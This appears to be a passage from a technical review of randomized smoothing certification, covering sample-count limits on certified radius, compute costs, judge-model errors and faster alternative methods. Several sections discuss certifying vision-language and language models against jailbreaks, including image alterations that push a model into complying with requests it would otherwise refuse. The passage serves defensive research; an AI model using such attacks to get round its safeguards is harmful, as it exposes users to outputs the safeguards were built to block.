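- For free-form answers, the judging model compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to the one with the same meaning, or starts a new class.

They add Gaussian noise to the image and leave the prompt unchanged, so the certificate covers only changes to the image. It covers the class of the answer but not its wording. Within the certified radius, the smoothed system returns "harmless", but any single noisy copy may still produce a harmful answer, and near the edge of the radius this could happen almost half the time. To be safe, the system would have to show the user one of the answers that the judging model classified as harmless.

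Seferis and colleagues certified that the answers of LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, stay harmless when an attacker changes the image. They used Gemma 2 to judge the answers and set σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The inputs come from earlier research on attacks that alter an image so that a model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers could not certify one prompt because LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers.

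With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 samples and about 50% of its value with 10,000. Seferis and colleagues see this as support for their scaling law. But the cap with 100 samples is 61% of the cap with 1,000 and 47% of the cap with 10,000. If LLaVA refused nearly every time on the prompts that could be certified, the radii would be close to the cap and the averages would show about the same ratios. So we can't tell from the averages alone whether the scaling law or the cap is responsible.

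Cutting the number of noise samples from 10,000 to 100 lowered certified accuracy by about 15%, averaged over all radii. The largest certifiable radius is 1.60 with 10,000 samples but 0.75 with 100, so certified accuracy between those radii falls to zero.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.75 on a 224 by 224 image allows every colour value to change by about half a step out of 255. With 10,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified allows a change of about one step.

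### Running times for vision-language models

Seferis and colleagues ran LLaVA on four A100s. Certification with up to about 50 noisy copies took about 1.6 seconds, no longer than a single answer, because the GPUs had unused capacity. Beyond that, the time grew with the number of copies. The table gives their measurements and an extrapolation beyond 1,000 copies that assumes time stays proportional to the number of copies.

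| Noisy copies | Time on four A100s | Radius cap at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 seconds | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.8 seconds | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 38 seconds | 1.23 |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 6 minutes | 1.60 |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 63 minutes | 1.91 |

The extrapolation may underestimate the time, because 1,000 copies took almost 14 times as long as 100, rather than 10 times. Seferis and colleagues expect twice as many GPUs to halve the time. They also warn that a commercial service usually fills its batches with requests from many users. The noisy copies then use GPU capacity that could serve paying customers, so even 50 copies add significant expense.

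The next table compares the GPU time per input for each base classifier. The ImageNet denoiser row assumes that 1.5 seconds is the time for a batch of 32, and the LLaVA row uses the measurement at 1,000 copies.

| Base classifier | GPU | Copies per second per GPU | GPU time for 10,000 copies | GPU time for 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | RTX 2080 Ti | 6,700 | 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds |
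| ResNet-50, ImageNet | RTX 2080 Ti | 910 | 11 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Denoiser and classifier, CIFAR-10 | A100 | 825 | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Denoiser and classifier, ImageNet | A100 | 21 | 8 minutes | 78 minutes |
| LLaVA 1.6 | A100 | 6.6 | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours |

With 100,000 copies, certifying 1,000 prompts for LLaVA would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, almost three times as much as certifying the entire ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50. Part of the reason is that LLaVA generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a separate run of the network. An answer of 100 tokens takes about 100 runs, so shorter answers would reduce the time.

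### When the judging model makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid as long as the judging model is wrong less than half the time, even if nobody knows its exact error rate. Let p be the true probability that an answer is harmless, q the probability that the judging model labels it harmless, and ε its error rate. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, then

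q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

When p is above 1/2, these mistakes remove more votes from the majority than they add, so q is never larger than p. For example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, q is 0.82. A lower bound on q is therefore also a lower bound on p, but using it makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

The proof fails if the judging model makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If it never rejects a harmless answer but accepts some harmful ones, q is larger than p, and the certified radius can be too large. If it accepts fewer than half of the harmful answers, the true share of harmful answers is less than twice the share it rejects. With 100,000 unanimous votes, allowing for this factor of two reduces the lower bound on p from 0.999931 to 0.999862 and the cap on the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

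The loss in radius is larger when the votes are less one-sided. A lower bound of 0.9 on q would give a radius of 1.28σ without the correction, but the corrected bound on p is 0.8, which gives 0.84σ. If the bound on q is 0.75 or less, the input can't be certified.

These corrections require the judging model to catch at least half of the harmful answers, which is a stronger condition than being right more than half the time overall. Suppose that 40% of the answers are harmful and the judging model labels everything harmless. It is right 60% of the time, but the votes are unanimous, so 100,000 samples give a certified radius of 3.81σ. The true probability of a harmless answer is 0.6, for which the theorem gives a radius of only 0.25σ. Even an overall error rate of 1% lowers the cap to 2.32σ if every mistake could favour the majority.

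A safer approach is to treat the vision-language model and the judging model together as f. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows f to be random, so either model may give different answers to the same input. The certificate then holds even if the judging model is inaccurate, but it guarantees only that the judging model's majority label won't change. An attacker could still look for an altered image that leads to harmful answers the judging model accepts.

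The algorithm that Seferis and colleagues describe uses the same noisy copies to choose the majority class and to count its votes, whereas CERTIFY uses separate copies. With two classes, reusing the copies can at most double the failure probability. Halving α corrects for this and lowers the cap at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) also certifies a vision-language model's answers to medical questions. It uses the same Gaussian noise and computes the radius as σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the majority answer's probability, so the same cap applies.

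### Language models and changes to words

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because adding 0.3 to a word has no meaning. Researchers instead delete, hide or replace words at random and work out how many words can be changed without changing the answer. The lower bound on p_A after a unanimous vote is still α^(1/n), since the votes are independent yes-or-no outcomes. However, the radius is calculated from p_A differently, and it is a whole number of edits.

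*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies whether a prompt is safe or harmful by running the model on random selections of the prompt's tokens. If a selection contains none of the attacker's edits, the model's input is the same as it would have been without the attack. Such a selection has probability P₀, so the edits can lower the label's probability p_A by at most 1 − P₀. With two labels, the answer can't change if the lower bound on p_A is above 3/2 − P₀.

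Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens and that the model sees 20 of them each time.

| Edited tokens | P₀ | Lower bound needed on p_A | Unanimous votes needed at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.862 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.992 | 850 |
| 4 | 0.403 | above 1 | impossible |

In this example, 850 samples are enough to certify three edits, but no number of samples can certify four because the noise itself sets a limit. With Gaussian noise, the cap keeps rising as n grows. Showing the model only 10 tokens at a time would raise the limit to six edits, but the model would make more mistakes because it sees less of the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* describes the same trade-off and chooses the number of tokens by testing several values.

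*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses many more samples, a million per harmful prompt, with a confidence level of 99%. If all the samples agree, the lower bound is 0.9999954, which would allow a radius of about 4.4σ with Gaussian noise. With random token replacement, a GPT-4o model that detects harmful prompts had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. At the rate measured for LLaVA on four A100s, a million answers would take almost 11 hours per prompt, although a detector that returns only a label would be faster.

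The number of noise samples per input varies by a factor of 5,000 across large models. Li's network traffic classifiers use the fewest, at 200. The table assumes α = 0.001 except in the last row.

| Work | Base classifier | Samples per input | Limit after a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Language models with 8 billion parameters | 200 | 1.83σ |
| Carlini and colleagues, ImageNet | Denoiser and image classifier | 10,000 | 3.20σ |
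| Shpilevskiy and colleagues | 20-step denoiser and image classifier | 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| Seferis and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6 | up to 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Denoiser and image classifier | 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* | GPT-4o and others | 1,000,000 | p_A of at least 0.9999954 (α = 0.01) |

### Robots

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one needs its own certificate. With 1,000 noisy copies per decision at LLaVA's measured speed, a task with 100 decisions would take over an hour to certify. If all 100 certificates must hold at once with 99.9% confidence, α is 0.00001 for each, and the largest certifiable radius falls from 2.46σ to about 2.3σ.

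The certified radius also depends on how similar the available commands are. Seferis and colleagues give the example of a service robot with separate commands for turning left slowly and turning left fast. The model might choose the slow turn on 55% of noisy copies and the fast turn on 45%. The certified radius is then at most 0.13σ, even though the robot turns left every time. Grouping similar commands would raise p_A, but the certificate would no longer cover the speed.

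Many robot models output continuous movements rather than commands from a list, so there are no votes to count. For these models, *CertVLA* (2026) instead bases its certified defense on how consistent the model's actions are and on a calibration over whole episodes.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) smooths controllers that steer several agents to their goals without collisions. At σ = 0.10, the largest average certified radius was 0.207, or 2.07σ. An average can't exceed the cap, so at α = 0.001 this result needs at least about 350 samples per decision. With no attack, smoothing lowered every tested controller's success rate to about 65%. The paper therefore deploys the controller without smoothing and uses the certificate only to check how smoothly the trained controller behaves. The certified radius does not apply to the deployed controller.

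## Can the cap be raised without more samples?

The radius cap, σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), applies when σ is fixed and the rule meets the premises of the optimality proof, which are that it counts independent votes from a single classifier, works for every possible p_A, adds no randomness and uses no other fact about f. A method that drops one of these premises, or changes σ, may certify a larger radius from the same number of samples. The gain is sometimes tiny, and some methods give a weaker guarantee in return.

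### More noise

Doubling σ doubles the cap. Doubling it with more samples alone would take over 500 trillion samples instead of 100,000. The guarantee is as strong as before, but it covers a different smoothed classifier, which makes more mistakes. In ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, the share of images labelled correctly fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

Raising σ also lowers accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with σ = 1 beat the one with σ = 0.5 only at radii above 1, about half the cap for σ = 0.5.

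### A random bound

Voráček makes use of the 0.1% chance of error that the Clopper-Pearson bound leaves unused when p_A is above α^(1/n). His version draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each certificate. When it tests a candidate p, it counts the probability of more than k votes in full, but multiplies the probability of exactly k votes by U. After a unanimous vote, more than n votes are impossible, so a candidate survives only if U·p^n > α, and the bound is

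(α/U)^(1/n).

Since U is below 1, this bound is always higher than α^(1/n), but usually only slightly. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, it raises the average radius after a unanimous vote from 3.81σ to about 3.85σ, roughly the same gain as taking a fifth more samples.

| Certified radius | Share of unanimous votes that give at least this radius |
|---|---|
| 3.81σ | 100% |
| 3.85σ | 37% |
| 3.9σ | 12% |
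| 4σ | 2.4% |
| 4.2σ | 0.4% |
| Infinite | 0.1% |

No other valid rule can improve on these shares. Suppose the true radius is exactly 4σ, so p_A is Φ(4). About 4.2% of batches are then unanimous. If a rule returned more than 4σ after more than 2.4% of unanimous votes, it would issue a false certificate in more than 0.1% of all runs. Voráček proves in general that any other valid interval includes a given value below the true p_A at least as often as the randomized one does.

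The last row of the table comes from a gap in the definition. When U is at most α, no p between 0 and 1 satisfies U·p^n > α, so the rule excludes every p_A. Voráček does not discuss this case. Setting the bound to 1 would give an infinite radius, which is almost certainly false for a real network. The 0.1% error rate that the guarantee allows covers these certificates, but nobody should act on one. A program can return the ordinary bound α^(1/n) instead, which keeps the guarantee because lowering a lower bound never makes a certificate false.

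Randomization also makes the result harder to reproduce, since the same votes can give different radii. The guarantee requires drawing U once per certificate and using that draw whatever its value, so redrawing U until the radius looks good invalidates the certificate.

### Stopping early

CERTIFY fixes the number of samples in advance. Computing an ordinary bound after every batch and stopping at the best one gives many chances to overestimate p_A, so the total chance of error can be far above α. Voráček avoids this with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every vote, with all the bounds holding at once with probability at least 1 − α.

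Early stopping saves many samples when we only need to know whether an input reaches a given radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, deciding whether images reached radius 2 took 2,130 samples per image on average. But early stopping can't raise the cap. Its bound after n votes is still a valid lower bound computed from n votes, so after a unanimous vote the bound can't exceed α^(1/n) unless the method also uses randomization.

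In fact it is lower, because the bounds after all the earlier votes must hold too. One of Voráček's two methods tests each candidate p with an imaginary betting game that is fair if p is the true probability. The bettor stakes money on the next vote, and the method discards p once the bettor's money has grown by a factor of 1/α. After n unanimous votes the money has grown by a factor of about 1/(p^n·√(πn)), which gives the lower bound

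(α/√(πn))^(1/n).

For 100,000 votes the radius is 3.65σ. The second method computes a Clopper-Pearson bound each time the number of samples doubles, using a smaller share of α for each new bound. At 100,000 votes, its latest bound is the one computed at 65,536 votes, which gives a radius of about 3.55σ.

Voráček gives a limit on how fast any confidence sequence can narrow. After t votes, its width is at least of order √((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t), where the ln ln t term comes from checking at every step. He also compares the number of samples his methods need with the number needed by a 1940s test by Abraham Wald, which is unusable in practice because it requires the true probability in advance. If that probability is 1, each agreeing vote multiplies the evidence against a radius below r by 1/Φ(r/σ), and the test stops when the evidence reaches 1/α. This takes ln α / ln Φ(r/σ) votes, the same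 number that a fixed sample needs. Certifying 4σ takes 218,000 unanimous votes with Wald's test and about 441,000 with the betting method.

Early stopping with a confidence sequence lets the user keep sampling the images whose votes are still unanimous and stop on the others. With CERTIFY, the user can't draw more copies after 100,000 unanimous votes and compute another bound at the same confidence level, because the first bound has already used the whole α.

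### The runner-up and averaged scores

Estimating the runner-up's probability p_B, instead of replacing it with 1 − p_A, helps when the other votes are spread over several classes. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.2, the radius is 0.36σ, while using 1 − p_A certifies nothing. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05, the radius is 1.46σ instead of 1.28σ.

On CIFAR-10, a difficult dataset, Voráček raised the average certified radius of a classifier with σ = 1 from 0.50 to 0.61 by also bounding the runner-up's probability. How he split α between the two bounds made little difference.

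After a unanimous vote there is no gain. The two bounds must share α, and splitting it equally lowers the cap at 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

Averaging scores is another alternative to counting votes. Most classifiers give each label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The theorem also covers the average score because it allows f to be random, so a score of 0.9 for "cat" can be treated as picking "cat" with probability 0.9.

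Averaging scores instead of counting votes helps when f often narrowly picks the wrong label. Suppose f gives "cat" a score of 0.9 on 60% of the noisy copies. On the other 40%, it gives "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.51. Counting votes gives a p_A of 0.6, which supports a radius of at most 0.25σ. The average score for "cat" is 0.736, which supports a radius of 0.63σ.

Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting its votes can't raise the cap. A bound for scores must also hold when every score is 0 or 1, which is the same as voting, so n scores of exactly 1 can't give a bound above α^(1/n). In practice, scores usually give a smaller radius. If f gives the right label a score of 0.99 on every copy, the average score certifies only 2.33σ even with unlimited samples, while 100,000 votes certify 3.81σ.

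### A second noise distribution

Many classifiers have the same p_A at a given input, and the theorem's radius must hold for the worst of them. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue that p_A gives too little information about f, and that certificates could improve without any loss of accuracy. They keep the noise that defines g, so its predictions don't change, but also run f under other noise distributions to learn more about it. The radius then has to hold only for classifiers that match all the results.

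They first measure how much a certificate based on a single noise distribution can underestimate a classifier's robustness. Their examples use noise spread evenly over a ball and a classifier whose decision boundary is a cone. The underestimate grows as the cone gets sharper and the dimension increases. In the extreme case, the certified lower bound on the probability of the right label is zero, even though no attack of the allowed size could lower that probability at all.

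They also looked for this effect in three trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. If a single-noise certificate is the best possible at an input, the label's probability must fall when the ball of noise gets slightly larger. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, that probability rose instead, so better information about f could have improved those certificates.

Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough noise distributions can bring the certified radius as close to the true radius as desired. In their proof, the number of distributions grows exponentially with the input dimension, though they need far fewer when something is already known about the shape of the decision boundary. Each distribution also needs its own samples and a share of α.

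In 2022, Linyi Li and colleagues proposed double sampling randomized smoothing, a version with only one extra distribution. They prove that the certified radius can grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The proof assumes that f correctly labels essentially every copy whose noise is shorter than a certain length.

The length of the noise can matter. On a 224 by 224 colour image, for example, the length of a Gaussian noise vector averages about 388σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. Suppose f is right whenever the noise is among the shortest 60% and wrong otherwise, so that p_A is 0.6. The ordinary theorem certifies a radius of 0.25σ, because it assumes the worst case, in which the errors fill a half-space in the direction of the attack.

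If another 50,000 votes use only the shortest 60% of noise vectors and all agree, errors among short vectors must be rare and can't fill such a half-space. Moving the image by a few σ hardly changes how far its noisy copies lie from the original image, so only about 40% of them fall in the region of errors. By my estimate of the worst case, the certified radius rises to about 2.6σ, ten times the ordinary one.

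When both sets of votes are unanimous, the second adds almost nothing, because it shows that errors are rare among short noise vectors and the first has already shown that they are rare among all noise vectors. For a classifier with a flat boundary, no valid method can certify a radius beyond that boundary if 100,000 votes split between the two kinds of noise would be unanimous with probability above α. Restricting the noise to shorter vectors hardly changes how often a noisy copy crosses the boundary, so the limit stays at about 3.81σ. With α split equally between two sets of 50,000 votes, the ordinary theorem gives 3.61σ.

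Wider noise doesn't solve this problem for images. Noise with standard deviation 2σ would often cross a flat boundary 6σ away, which ordinary noise would almost never reach. But its vectors are about 776σ long, while those that determine g's answer are about 388σ long, so the two almost never overlap. A classifier could make all its errors at lengths near 388σ, and the wider noise would miss them.

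The flat boundary also shows that the certified radius can't keep growing in proportion to √d with a fixed number of samples. Along any one direction, noise of total length σ√d has a typical size of only σ, whatever the dimension. If a flat boundary is some fixed multiple of σ away, the votes will therefore often be unanimous, and a method that certified a radius proportional to √d would certify past the boundary once d was large enough. The theorem avoids this conflict by assuming that f makes no errors on shorter noise, which no finite number of votes can establish.

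### Learning from other inputs

CERTIFY collects new votes for every input. *RRISE* replaces those votes with the predictions of a second network, the surrogate, which reads the image without noise and predicts the share of votes that each label would get. The surrogate learns from vote shares over 10,000 noisy copies of each training image.

The surrogate can be wrong, so the method subtracts a safety margin, the offset δ. To set it, the developer takes a set of calibration images that the surrogate has not seen in training. For each one, the developer computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the surrogate's label with failure probability β, and records how far the surrogate's top probability q_A exceeds this bound. The offset is large enough to cover all but a share γ of these errors. A new image then needs one run of the surrogate, and its certified radius is

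σ·Φ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

Since q_A is at most 1, the radius can't exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). This limit doesn't depend directly on the number of samples, but it is hard to make large. An offset of δ = 0.01 limits the radius to 2.33σ, and exceeding the cap for 100,000 samples requires an offset below 0.00007.

The sampled votes also limit the offset. If each calibration image gets 10,000 noisy copies and β is 0.001, no lower bound can exceed 0.99931, which corresponds to a radius of 3.20σ. A calibration image with a q_A close to 1 then always has a measured error of at least q_A − 0.99931. So a new input can get a radius above 3.20σ only if its q_A is higher than that of all but a share γ of the calibration images. The share of inputs that can exceed the cap is no larger than γ, the share on which the calibration is allowed to fail.

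The guarantee also differs from CERTIFY's. CERTIFY limits the chance of a false certificate to α for every input separately, while *RRISE* limits it to β + γ on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. Some kinds of image could therefore always receive false certificates, as long as they are rare enough. *RRISE* notes that a change in the type of input may require a new calibration.

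An attacker might also alter an image in a way that fools the surrogate even if it would not fool g. Under the certificate, g's label stays the same near the original image, but users receive the surrogate's label, and the surrogate does not add noise to its input. Altered images don't come from the calibration distribution, so the offset may be too small for them.

The paper compared *RRISE* with standard certification using 10,000 samples on four image datasets. The table gives the share of images that each method labelled correctly with a radius above zero, and the number of inputs after which *RRISE* needs less computation in total.

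| Dataset | Standard certification | *RRISE* | Inputs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,000 |

Most of the initial computation is for the training data. On CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images with 10,000 noisy copies each take 500 million forward passes. Compared with methods that already use fewer samples on easy inputs, the break-even point is later, between about 165,000 and 425,000 inputs.

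These results use a total failure probability of 0.25 for both *RRISE* and standard certification, so up to a quarter of the lower bounds may be too high. The usual level is 0.001, which takes more than 1,000 calibration images to reach. With barely enough images, the offset equals the largest error found, so a single badly misjudged image can determine the radius for every input. The paper reports certified accuracy only at radii up to 0.7σ on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't test whether the method can certify radii near the cap.

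### A formula in place of votes

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* runs f on the original image only and estimates how noise would change the output. It approximates all but the last layer of the network by a linear function near the image, which turns Gaussian noise in the input into approximately Gaussian noise in the label scores. It then replaces the distribution of these scores with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability, and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound and a radius in the usual way.

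The formula for the cap still applies, and gives 3.79σ because the method uses half of its failure probability for the bound. But the samples no longer require running the network, so they take almost no compute. A billion of them would raise the cap to 5.66σ.

The theorem would not certify this larger radius. The confidence bound covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet samples, not how often f returns the label on noisy copies. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little, but its bound on the error contains an unspecified constant, and the method doesn't subtract the error from the radius.

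The proof also doesn't cover the error of the linear approximation, and the paper justifies that approximation for small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The approximation changes from image to image, but the theorem requires the same f everywhere.

The paper's own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using networks trained without noise, standard smoothing with 100,000 samples certified the correct label for 8.4% of images, and the new method did so for 85.4%. At radius 1, the figures were 0% and 75.2%.

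Standard smoothing with this many samples certifies almost every image whose p_A is above about 0.51. If the new method's certificates held for the smoothed classifier, standard smoothing would have certified nearly all the same images. If both results come from the same network, about 77% of the images received a certificate that is inconsistent with the network's votes.

The paper presents the higher accuracy as an advantage because the method works without training on noisy images. It also reports that such training slightly lowers the method's certified accuracy, and suggests that the approximation is less accurate for networks trained this way. For standard smoothing, the same training raised the share of certified images from 8.4% to 63.4%.
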